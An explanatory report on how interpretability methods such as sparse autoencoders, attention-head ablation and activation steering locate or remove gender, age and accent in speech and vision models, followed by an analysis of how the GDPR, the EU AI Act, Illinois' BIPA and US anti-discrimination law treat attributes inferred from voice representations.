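To erase an attribute, someone has to choose it and collect labelled examples. Interpretability tools break a model into parts that a person can inspect, so in principle an auditor could find an attribute nobody thought to label, and an engineer could adjust one part and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers have tried this with sparse autoencoders, single attention heads and steering. So far these tools locate gender fairly well but accent and age poorly, and changing an attribute usually damages something else.

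### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a representation often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more properties than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained one for every encoder layer of a small Whisper model and a 12-layer HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. For a frame x, the network computes

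f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc turn the frame's 768 numbers into 6,144 feature activations f, and σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder weights W_dec then rebuild the frame as a sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. These directions are columns of W_dec, in the original representation space. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between the original and rebuilt frames.

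The sparsity rule σ matters most, because without it the network could copy its input and separate no features. Aparin and colleagues used batch top-k, which keeps the 50n largest activations in a batch of n frames and zeroes the others, so the average frame has 50 active features. A simpler rule, top-k, keeps exactly k activations for every input. An older rule adds the sum of all activations to the training loss as a penalty, which pushes most of them towards zero.

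This training uses no gender or accent labels, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, usually by checking which labelled recordings activate it.

### Features that change between runs

If a feature reflects something real in the model, a second autoencoder trained from different random starting weights should learn it too. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as a match if they fired together on more than half of the frames where either one fired. They report that over half the features are stable, but this depends on the layer.

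| HuBERT layer | Features with a match in the second run (of 6,144) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

Accent and age tend to be easiest to read in the first half of speech encoders or near the middle. Fewer than half of the features recurred in those layers. The comparison covers only HuBERT, so the stability of Whisper's features is unknown.

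The autoencoder also spread accent across many features. The researchers ranked the features by how well each one separated five accents, then deleted them in that order. They had to delete about 2,000 features, a third of the total, to remove the accent information. For simpler attributes such as gender, 10 to 150 features were enough to predict most of what could be predicted. As with single directions, a few features can be enough to predict an attribute even though deleting them would not hide it.

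The study's headline figure, that erasing a concept takes only 19% to 27% of the features, comes from a different experiment, on the spoken letter "A". Deleting 1,152 features (19%) made "A" almost unrecognisable, while a classifier could still recognise the other vowels until more than 27% were gone. Even 19% of the features is not a compact location, and the number depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, the classifier stopped recognising "A" after 160 to 400 deletions. Aparin and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the penalty may hide information that is still there. However, their unpenalised classifiers had more features than training examples and were numerically unstable, and the recordings came from five speakers.

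The same features worked better for controlling something simpler than a personal attribute. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Adjusting 100 features cut these false detections from 37% to 11% of non-speech clips on average, while the word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the adjustment raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

### Accent, age and gender in speech codecs

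Neural audio codecs keep much of the speaker's voice when they compress speech into codes. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder could isolate accent in four of them. They averaged each clip into one vector, trained top-k autoencoders with 16 combinations of size and sparsity, and trained a classifier on the resulting features to tell American from British speakers. Their measure is

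ΔF1 = F1 from the sparse features − F1 from the original vector

A loss near zero means the sparse features kept the accent information. With the strictest sparsity, the loss was 5 to 6 points for SpeechTokenizer, 3 to 9 for DAC, 6 to 10 for Mimi and 16 to 20 for a medium-bitrate version of EnCodec. SpeechTokenizer had the highest score before sparsification, at 92%, compared with about 80% for DAC and EnCodec.

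Wang and colleagues then separated information about which features fired from information about how strongly they fired. SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, which learned partly by imitating HuBERT or WavLM, represented accent mainly in which features fired. With only the strengths, SpeechTokenizer lost 24 to 29 points. DAC lost 10 to 12 points with only the list of active features and 3 to 5 with only the strengths, so an auditor who checks only which features fire for which speakers would underestimate how much accent information DAC retains. For EnCodec, the list of active features was nearly useless. In one setting the score fell to 41%, the same as labeling every speaker American.

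An auditor would want to point to a single feature that represents an accent, but these scores show only that the sparse features retain accent information as a group.

A follow-up paper with the same main title tested this more directly by changing features and listening, with classifiers, to the result. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a fifth codec and looked for features linked to gender, age and accent. For each feature they computed

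s = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂ + c)

where r₁ and r₂ are how often the feature fires per clip in two groups, such as women and men, and c is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. They took the 30 features most typical of each group. To move a woman's voice towards a man's, they set the active "male" features to +α and the active "female" ones to −α, then rebuilt the sound.

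Gender was the easiest attribute to change. In all five codecs, a classifier's estimated probability that a woman's voice was female dropped close to zero, and in three of them the estimate for men's voices rose to almost 100%. The classifier's age estimate for older voices fell in every codec, but making young voices sound older worked unevenly. The largest shift raised the estimate for speakers aged 18 to 30 to 52 years, and in EnCodec the estimate never rose above its starting point. Changing American accents to South Asian ones was also less successful than the reverse.

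Some of these shifts appeared at α = 0, when the procedure only deletes the 60 selected features. Deletion is the same edit in both directions, so part of the apparent control may reflect how the classifiers label speech with features missing. Random features caused much smaller shifts, though the researchers checked this in only one codec. They also selected the features and measured the effect on the same labelled clips, so the results are a weaker guide to new speakers.

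Steering generally raised the word error rate and lowered the predicted sound quality. The selected features evidently encode some of the speech content as well as information about the speaker.

### Taking gender out of image search

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to try to make search results fairer. The autoencoder had 16,384 features and was trained on image representations from the image-caption model CLIP. They measured how far the mix of men and women in the top 500 results departed from the mix in the whole collection, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match. They also checked how well a classifier could still recognise hair colour in the group where it did worst.

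The usual approach is to find the features linked to gender and subtract them. Using celebrity photographs, the table compares the researchers' alternative with two versions of this approach, which differ in how they choose the 16 features to subtract.

| Method | Gender skew in search results | Hair-colour AUC, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Subtract features that a linear probe relied on | 0.260 | 0.521 |
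| Subtract features that differed most between men and women | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out one combined direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Subtracting features either made the skew worse or fixed it at the cost of reducing hair-colour recognition almost to guessing. Bărbălau and colleagues explain that the features do not stand for "male" or "female" alone, but for something closer to "human and male". Deleting them also deletes information about people in general, including hair. Their alternative combines the encoder weights e of the chosen features into one direction,

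v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₆e₁₆

with weights w from a classifier trained to tell men from women. The "human" part should cancel out, leaving the difference between male and female. Projecting out v is then the ordinary erasure of a single direction.

The autoencoder seems to help. A direction trained on CLIP's representations without it increased the skew to 0.146, perhaps because the unrestricted classifier picked up things that merely accompany gender in the photographs. But the method needs images labelled by gender, and its final step handles only attributes with two values. The tests measured the mix of search results, so they don't show whether a probe could still detect gender afterwards. The drawbacks of subtraction also vary by dataset. On FairFace, a more balanced collection of faces, subtracting features cut the skew from 0.130 to 0.057.

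In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed sparse features for blond hair so that CLIP would classify gender more accurately without relying on hair colour. They also found that only some features were usable as controls. In a sample of 12,000 features from a late layer, 1,322 pushed CLIP's output strongly towards a small number of concepts. Turning up the others had little effect or spread the effect over many concepts.

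### Attention heads

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which gathers information from different parts of the input. CLIP's final representation of an image is a sum of contributions, so researchers can calculate what each head added. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) used this to search the 384 heads of one CLIP model for gender and age bias.

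Researchers gave CLIP 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. For each attention head, they averaged its contribution over all images of an occupation and compared that average with CLIP's text representations of the occupation ("physician") and of demographic terms ("woman"). They flagged heads whose averages clearly aligned with one demographic term. To test the flagged heads, they replaced each head's output with its average over all images, which removes any information the head contributed about a particular photograph.

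The measure of bias is Cramér's V. For two groups it is

V = √(χ² / N)

where N is the number of images and χ² grows with the difference between the predictions for men and for women. V is zero if the predictions have the same distribution for both. Removing four heads lowered the average V across the occupations with significant gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Removing four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381.

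That is a small change overall, but it was concentrated in a few occupations. The table shows what the model called photographs of doctors.

| Heads removed | Women called "doctor" | Women called "nurse" | Men called "doctor" | Men called "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| One head in the last layer | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

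One head accounted for 87% of the reduction in V for doctors and about 90% for craftspeople. Much of the model's gender stereotyping in these occupations therefore seems to pass through this one head near the output.

Removing the four heads did not make the model neutral. Accuracy on doctors rose by 7.6 percentage points, but accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 because the model now classified more nurses as doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to diagnose bias, not to correct it.

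Age could not be localised in the same way. Removing the three heads flagged for age only lowered V for age from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age gap was among guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of the young ones and 44.8% of the older ones. Removing the heads made that bias slightly worse, although there were only 29 older guards. Age may be spread across many components, or the comparison with text may be a poor way to find it. The dominant gender head was also among the three flagged for age, so even the best-localised component is not specific to one attribute.

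The gender result may be partly due to how the researchers selected the heads. They tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for flagging heads and kept the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy, using the same images on which they reported the result. The random heads had no such advantage. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the effect is concentrated in one head and images of female doctors shifted mostly to the correct label.

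### Steering a recogniser towards another group

Steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's representations while the model runs, and needs neither an autoencoder nor a map of the heads. If a recogniser makes more errors for Spanish speakers than for native English speakers, steering could push the Spanish speakers' representations towards those of the English speakers. Bourrel and colleagues tested this on Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, using the same representations from which their probes had read sex, age and accent.

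They built the direction v in two ways. The centroid direction is the average representation of the target group minus that of the source group, the one with more errors. The probe direction comes from the weights of a linear probe trained to separate the groups, rescaled to the units of the original representation. During transcription, the method changes every frame h at one chosen layer to

h + α · v / ‖v‖

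where α sets the strength of the push. The recogniser's own weights stay as they were.

After trying many models, layers, steering strengths and pairs of groups, Bourrel and colleagues repeated 22 of the runs, including some that had looked bad. They measured how often a probe at the next layer assigned the steered clips to the target group, and how the word error rate changed. The table shows four of these runs.

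| Model | Direction | Clips | Assigned to target group | WER before | Change in WER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | men to women | 779 | 5.52% → 99.87% | 12.81% | −0.24 |
| HuBERT | teens to forties | 263 | 17.87% → 98.48% | 27.62% | −0.44 |
| HuBERT | Spanish to English speakers | 36 | 2.78% → 47.22% | 11.96% | −0.68 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | men to women | 779 | 8.09% → 99.87% | 36.76% | +0.12 |

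Steering almost completely changed the probe's answer in three of the four runs, but transcription barely changed, and in one run it got slightly worse. The largest improvement closed 0.684 points of an 8.662-point gap, or about 8%, which is one fewer error in every 146 words. It was measured on 36 recordings and came from the run in which the probe's answers changed least.

Of the 22 runs, 18 lowered the error rate, but the 95% interval excluded zero for only nine of them. Even those nine results probably overstate the effect, because the intervals do not account for the search that picked the runs. The researchers did not compare their directions with random ones of the same length, so some of the gains may have nothing to do with the attribute.

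In wav2vec 2.0, the effect of steering faded by the last layer, where the probe assigned 40.56% of steered clips to the target group, against 39.67% without steering. Fading cannot be the full explanation, because in Whisper the last layer's probe still classified 96.53% of the clips as female, yet the error rate fell by only a quarter of a point. Whisper's decoder may make little use of that direction. Steering may also do little because some groups get worse transcripts when their speech sounds are more scattered, as the experiments on single sounds suggest, and adding the same vector to every frame shifts the sounds without reducing that scatter.

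Probe accuracy was also an unreliable guide to which layer to steer. For sex in Whisper, the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there was 0.004. The probe did best at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent. Probes can therefore help in some cases, but nobody could know in advance which ones.

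The method would be hard to deploy even if it worked better. Bourrel and colleagues steered only the clips whose speakers the dataset listed as belonging to the source group. To do the same, a dictation service would have to ask users for their sex, age or first language, or infer it from their voices, before transcribing their speech. That would create a privacy risk for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

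### Steering that did reduce errors

Two other studies report much larger gains from steering. *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) computes accent directions from pairs of speakers reading the same sentence, one with the accent and one with a standard accent. Adding these directions to Qwen2-Audio's encoder lowered the word error rate by 4 to 34 percentage points across eight accents. Steering worked best in the middle layers (15 to 19 of 32). The largest drop was for Canadian speakers, from 37.3% to 3.5%.

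Matching the text should help because it keeps differences in wording from affecting the direction. Bourrel and colleagues' best run fits this explanation, since everyone in that archive reads the same passage, but its gain was tiny. Much of the contrast probably comes from how Sun and colleagues chose their test clips. The model had transcribed half of them perfectly and made errors on the other half, so if the average error rate is 37%, it must be around 75% on the half with errors. Errors that severe look more like a failure to transcribe at all than a misheard Canadian accent, and a push might fix that whatever the accent. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction and describe no separate set of clips for choosing among the 32 layers and four strengths.

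Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026), in *How to get the best and fairest performance*, tested the same kind of subtraction without matched sentences. Even with the best layer and strength reported for each setting, it lowered the character error rate by no more than 0.07 points on average. They then trained the vectors instead, keeping the recogniser frozen and adjusting one vector per layer to minimise transcription errors on a set of transcribed speech. The table gives character error rates on smart-speaker commands from about 1,000 people.

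| Model | No steering | Vectors trained on the whole collection | Trained on the speaker's dialect group | Trained on similar-sounding speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.82% | 5.75% | 5.68% | 5.39% |
| HuBERT | 5.84% | 4.14% | 3.80% | 3.50% |
| Whisper (small) | 3.87% | 2.89% | 2.82% | 2.65% |

Accuracy improved most for the speakers with the most errors, and the gaps between demographic groups shrank in every model, except for age in Whisper. Penalising speaker information during training, by comparison, left the gaps about the same. The method also works without demographic labels, because an algorithm can sort speakers into 100 groups by the sound of their voices.

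But vectors that ignored who was speaking achieved 73% to 85% of the best improvement, so most of the gain came from adapting the recogniser to short commands in that collection. The trained vectors are therefore not a way to control accent or age. The method also needs transcribed speech from the setting where it will run. Grouping speakers by voice avoids asking for labels, but the service still has to compute a profile of each voice to choose the right vectors.

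Attributes are easier to steer when they are part of the output. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) describes speech synthesisers that copy a reference voice along with its accent. Steering moved the generated speech from a Mandarin accent towards an American one and made the words easier for a speech recogniser to transcribe. The generated voice also scored as less similar to the reference speaker's, perhaps partly because the similarity measure is sensitive to accent.

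### Finding attributes nobody thought to label

Most of these methods can't discover an attribute, because the researcher has to choose one in advance. Steering needs two groups to compare, and the codec studies ranked features by labelled gender, age and accent. The search through CLIP's heads is slightly less restricted, because it also describes each head with the phrases that best explain its behaviour, from a list of about 3,500 visual concepts. It would still miss any attribute not on the list, and Yasser and colleagues had to add the gender and age terms themselves.

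Sparse autoencoders are the best candidate because they learn their features without labels. Aparin and colleagues tried to name the features automatically. For each feature, they joined the frames in which it fired into two-second clips, had a captioning model describe each clip, and asked GPT-4o mini to combine the descriptions. They found features for ringing alarms, birdsong and guitar playing, none of which appeared in the datasets' annotations.

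The captioning model named speech features badly because it had learned mostly from music and everyday sounds. It described a feature that fired on the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking", and would probably describe a feature for an Irish accent or a hoarse voice the same way. Searching with labels found single features for whispering and laughter, but the best whispering feature had an F1 score of only 0.6, and no feature was reliable for breathing.

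For an attribute the auditor already has labels for, a linear probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder and usually at least as good. Bărbălau and colleagues cite several evaluations in which sparse features offered no consistent advantage over probes, or did worse on data unlike the training data. Sparse autoencoders are more promising for suggesting attributes to test. An auditor could look for features that fire for some speakers and hardly ever for others, listen to the clips, and guess what the speakers have in common. Testing the guess then takes labels and a probe with a control task. Training the autoencoder twice and checking only the features that appear in both runs would save some of that work, because in HuBERT's early layers most features appear in only one.

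## What does the law say about attributes inferred but never requested?

Most of the relevant laws apply only once someone uses a system to infer an attribute or acts on the result. Two may apply earlier, while the attribute is merely present in stored representations: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if courts read its rules on sensitive data broadly, and Illinois' biometric privacy law, if the representations can identify the speaker, whatever else they contain.

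### Sensitive data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data. These are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person. Gender, age, accent and emotion are not on the list. A company that processes special category data needs both an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent, and the legal basis that Article 6 requires for any personal data.

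Data can also fall under Article 9 because of what they reveal indirectly. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 on a Lithuanian law that required people receiving public funds to file declarations of interest, which the authorities published online. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that the declarations covered the person's spouse or partner, whose name often allowed readers to deduce the person's sexual orientation. According to Pinsent Masons (2022), the Court held that data belong to Article 9's special categories if someone could infer a sensitive fact from them by comparison or deduction.

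A probe performs a kind of deduction, so a broad reading would treat stored speech representations as health data whenever a probe could detect an illness from them. The wording of Article 9 gives this reading some support, because it covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone but sets no such condition for health data. In a later case involving Meta, C-252/21, the Court again asked whether the processing allows sensitive information to be revealed.

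The main objection is that this reading has no obvious limit. Listeners can hear a stutter or slurred speech in an ordinary recording, so every recorded phone call would become health data. Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* argues that almost any information could lead someone to a sensitive fact, and notes that European regulators disagreed about whether using a dating app reveals a person's sexuality.

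It is also unsettled how reliable the deduction must be. A spouse's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, but a probe's output may be weak evidence of illness. Suppose 20 of 1,000 callers have an illness, and a probe flags 80% of them and 20% of the healthy callers. It flags 16 ill people and 196 healthy ones, so a flagged caller has about a 1 in 13 chance of being ill. A court could reasonably decide that such data do not reveal anyone's health. That argument is much weaker once a company has run the probe and written "probably ill" in a customer's file, because the label is a statement about health even if it is wrong.

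### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR, which covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition has no such requirement, according to a footnote in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. A representation computed from a voice could therefore be biometric data under the AI Act even if it can't identify anyone.

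However, the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation depend on what a system is for. The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and a biometric categorisation system as one "for the purpose of assigning natural persons to specific categories" from such data. A transcription model that happens to retain emotion or accent fits neither definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise argues that the categorisation ban depends on intended inference, not on the mere presence of biometric analysis.

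Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment and reads the exception narrowly, so an employer may not use a system to detect burnout or depression among staff. The Commission also says that detecting sickness is not emotion recognition, which is hard to reconcile with its position on depression. A voice test for Parkinson's disease would presumably fall outside the ban, although it would process health data under the GDPR.

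The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, and the Commission does not count written text as biometric. It therefore prohibits an employer from inferring anger from employees' voices, but not from transcripts of the same calls.

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans categorising individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits gender, age, health, accent and ethnic origin, although the GDPR lists ethnic origin alongside race. The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that claims to deduce a person's race from their voice, so a company could not avoid the ban by calling such a system an accent classifier.

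Systems that are not banned may still be "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight. Addleshaw Goddard lists the three high-risk biometric uses: remote identification, categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes, and emotion recognition. The table combines these rules for attributes inferred from a voice.

| Attribute | Special category under the GDPR | Banned by Article 5(1)(g) | High-risk |
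|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Already banned |
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Health | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emotion | No, unless it reveals health | No, but 5(1)(f) bans it at work and in education | Yes, elsewhere |
| Gender or age | No | No | Not for advertising; otherwise unclear |
| Accent | Only if it reveals ethnic origin | Only if used to infer race | Only if used to infer a protected attribute |

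The entry for gender and age is unclear. Discrimination law covers both, but the Commission's guidelines on banned practices tie the high-risk category to the GDPR's list, which includes neither. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that classifying people by age or gender for advertising is not high-risk, while classifying them by ethnic origin or health data is.

### Dates and disagreements

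The bans already apply. National authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the duties for high-risk uses of biometrics until 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of 5(1)(f) and (g) unchanged. The bans it added concern sexual images.

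The amendment also makes it easier to check systems for bias. To find out whether a recogniser makes more errors for one ethnic group, a company needs to know which speakers belong to it, and that information is sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose. The new Article 4a extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models and to the organisations that use them, but does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Anyone relying on it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

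Lawyers disagree about several points in the bans, including how far the emotion ban reaches. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines extends it to technology that is merely capable of inferring emotions when a company puts it on the market. Read literally, this could cover an audio language model sold to employers for taking minutes. A narrower reading is more likely to prevail, because the guidelines also rely on the Act's definition, which refers to purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

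The ban in Article 5(1)(g) covers only systems that categorise people individually. The Future of Privacy Forum treats software that estimates the age, gender or ethnicity of an audience as categorising a group, which would put it outside the ban, but the Commission lists the same kind of software as an example of individual categorisation. The Commission's view is more convincing for voices, since software has to classify each caller before it can count how many have a particular background.

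The EU's GDPR and AI Act can also conflict. The GDPR could permit a voice analysis that infers race if the person explicitly consents, but the AI Act bans it. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the GDPR takes priority, because the AI Act states that it does not affect the GDPR. The Forum also asks for further guidance.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects a short list of identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing why it wants the identifier and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA lawsuit about recognising faces in photographs.

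A voiceprint identifies a speaker, so a company that infers a caller's age or illness but cannot recognise the caller would probably not break this law. A company that can recognise the caller needs a release even if it infers nothing else.

He et al. explain that courts do not treat a recording alone as a voiceprint, but data extracted from it can be one if it enables identification. Plaintiffs therefore have to show that the company's data could identify them. In a 2022 case, a court cited a McDonald's patent in finding it plausible that the company could recognise repeat drive-through customers by voice. In 2024, another court let a claim against Meta proceed on the basis that its services could match users' voices to a profile, even if Meta had never identified the plaintiff that way.

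In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to throw out an Illinois woman's claim that Meta had collected voiceprints of Messenger users, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). The two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. The ruling doesn't establish that Meta made voiceprints.

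Consent can defeat a similar claim. In September 2026, Meta won dismissal of a separate suit in California because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*), but the Illinois claim continues.

In a complaint filed in August 2026, customers claim that Walmart uses AI to turn calls to its service line into voiceprints that can identify callers later (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*). They say that a recorded message mentioned only recording for business purposes, including fraud prevention. They allege that Walmart gave no written explanation, obtained no written release, and did not ask permission to share the data. They do not need to show that Walmart inferred anything else about them. These are allegations,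 but the mention of fraud prevention helps the plaintiffs, since recognising a caller's voice is one way to prevent fraud.

Other US privacy claims may require more than showing that a system could access personal information. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google's Gemini could read their private messages. Bleicher and Landis (2026) report in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that the court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the users had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed or explained how they had been harmed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. By the court's reasoning, a person who shows only that a probe could read an illness from a stored representation would struggle to sue in a US federal court.

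### When a decision turns on a voice

Anti-discrimination law applies to decisions, whether or not anyone inferred an attribute. US federal statutes prohibit discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex, national origin, age and disability in areas including employment and housing. Under the disparate impact doctrine, established by the Supreme Court in 1971, an employer can break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms one group and lacks a sufficient business justification. An employee with a foreign accent could challenge a system that scores accented speakers lower, even if the system never labels anyone's accent.

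This makes anti-discrimination law better suited than the AI Act to some of the behaviour measured in audio language models. If a model recommends women for promotion less often than men who say the same sentence, it has not necessarily assigned anyone to a category, so it may not count as a biometric categorisation system. However, the difference in outcomes is still evidence of discrimination.

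Suppliers may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court accepted that a company selling hiring software could be liable as an employer's agent when its tools recommended or rejected candidates. But a plaintiff needs evidence that outcomes differ between groups, and a single rejected applicant rarely has it. Showing that an encoder retains gender would not prove that outcomes differ.

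### A call centre that only wants transcripts

Suppose a bank runs a call centre for customers in the EU and Illinois. Its speech recogniser produces representations of each call, and the bank stores them under the customer's account number so that it can redo the transcripts when the software improves. The bank could train a probe to detect the caller's accent and some illnesses from these representations, but it has not done so. The table shows what changes legally if it does.

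| Law | The bank only stores the representations | It runs a probe for accent or illness | It acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Ordinary duties; Article 9 disputed | Article 9 applies to illness, and to accent if it reveals ethnic origin | The same |
| AI Act | No biometric rules apply | Banned if the aim is to infer race; high-risk if it is to infer ethnic origin or health | The same |
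| BIPA | Written notice and release, if the data can identify callers | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| US anti-discrimination law | Does not apply | Does not apply | May apply, depending on the decision |

The representations are personal data even while nobody uses them, because the account number links them to a customer. The bank needs a legal basis under Article 6 and has to limit what it keeps, for how long and for what purpose. If courts adopt the broad reading of C-184/20, it also needs an Article 9 exception, probably explicit consent from every caller. The bank's best argument is that it processes the calls to obtain words and has no means of detecting illness from them. The best reply to this is that training a probe takes little work and anyone who stole the data could do it.

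Under BIPA, the dispute would be about whether the stored representations can identify callers, and the answer might depend on which layer the bank stores. In Google's Gemma model, for example, a probe could identify speakers almost perfectly from an early layer but hardly at all from the last one, so the early layer's representations look much more like voiceprints. If the bank had no written releases from 10,000 callers in Illinois, one negligent violation per caller would cost it $10 million. The bank would argue that it never compared voices, but in the 2024 case against Meta the capacity to identify the plaintiff was enough for the claim to proceed.

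Now suppose the bank adds an accent probe so that it can send each call to a recogniser tuned for that accent. The AI Act excludes categorisation that is ancillary to another service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The bank could claim this exclusion, but strict necessity would be hard to prove because a recogniser works without knowing the accent, though less accurately. Even without the exclusion, the system may not be high-risk if the bank intends only to choose a recogniser and not to infer ethnic origin. Cuatrecasas's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems says that classification depends on the intended purpose. Buying the encoder and the probe separately would not necessarily exempt the bank, because the Commission may assess components as one system if together they materially influence a decision, according to Hogan Lovells.

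Detecting emotion raises a different problem, because a call includes both a customer and an employee. The Commission allows a call centre to track customers' anger, for example to help staff cope, but not employees' anger. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* interprets this as allowing a system to track customers only if it does not track employees at the same time. The Commission is more lenient about systems that unavoidably infer employees' emotions while monitoring for something else, such as aggression in a stadium. A bank that can record the two sides of a call separately would struggle to argue that analysing its employees was unavoidable.

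US wiretap law adds a duty even if nobody analyses the voice. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant alleges that the recording notice did not tell her that an outside AI company would receive the call and use it to improve its models. If the bank's recogniser comes from a supplier that trains on customers' calls, the usual recording notice may not be enough in California.

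Deleting the representations once the transcript exists is the simplest way to avoid most of these disputes, and it fits He and colleagues' principle of least privilege. The transcript would still be personal data, and it would contain health information if the caller mentioned a diagnosis. Keeping the representations but erasing accent and illness from them would be a weaker defence, because nonlinear probes can often still recover an erased attribute, and an opponent's expert would need only one probe that works.
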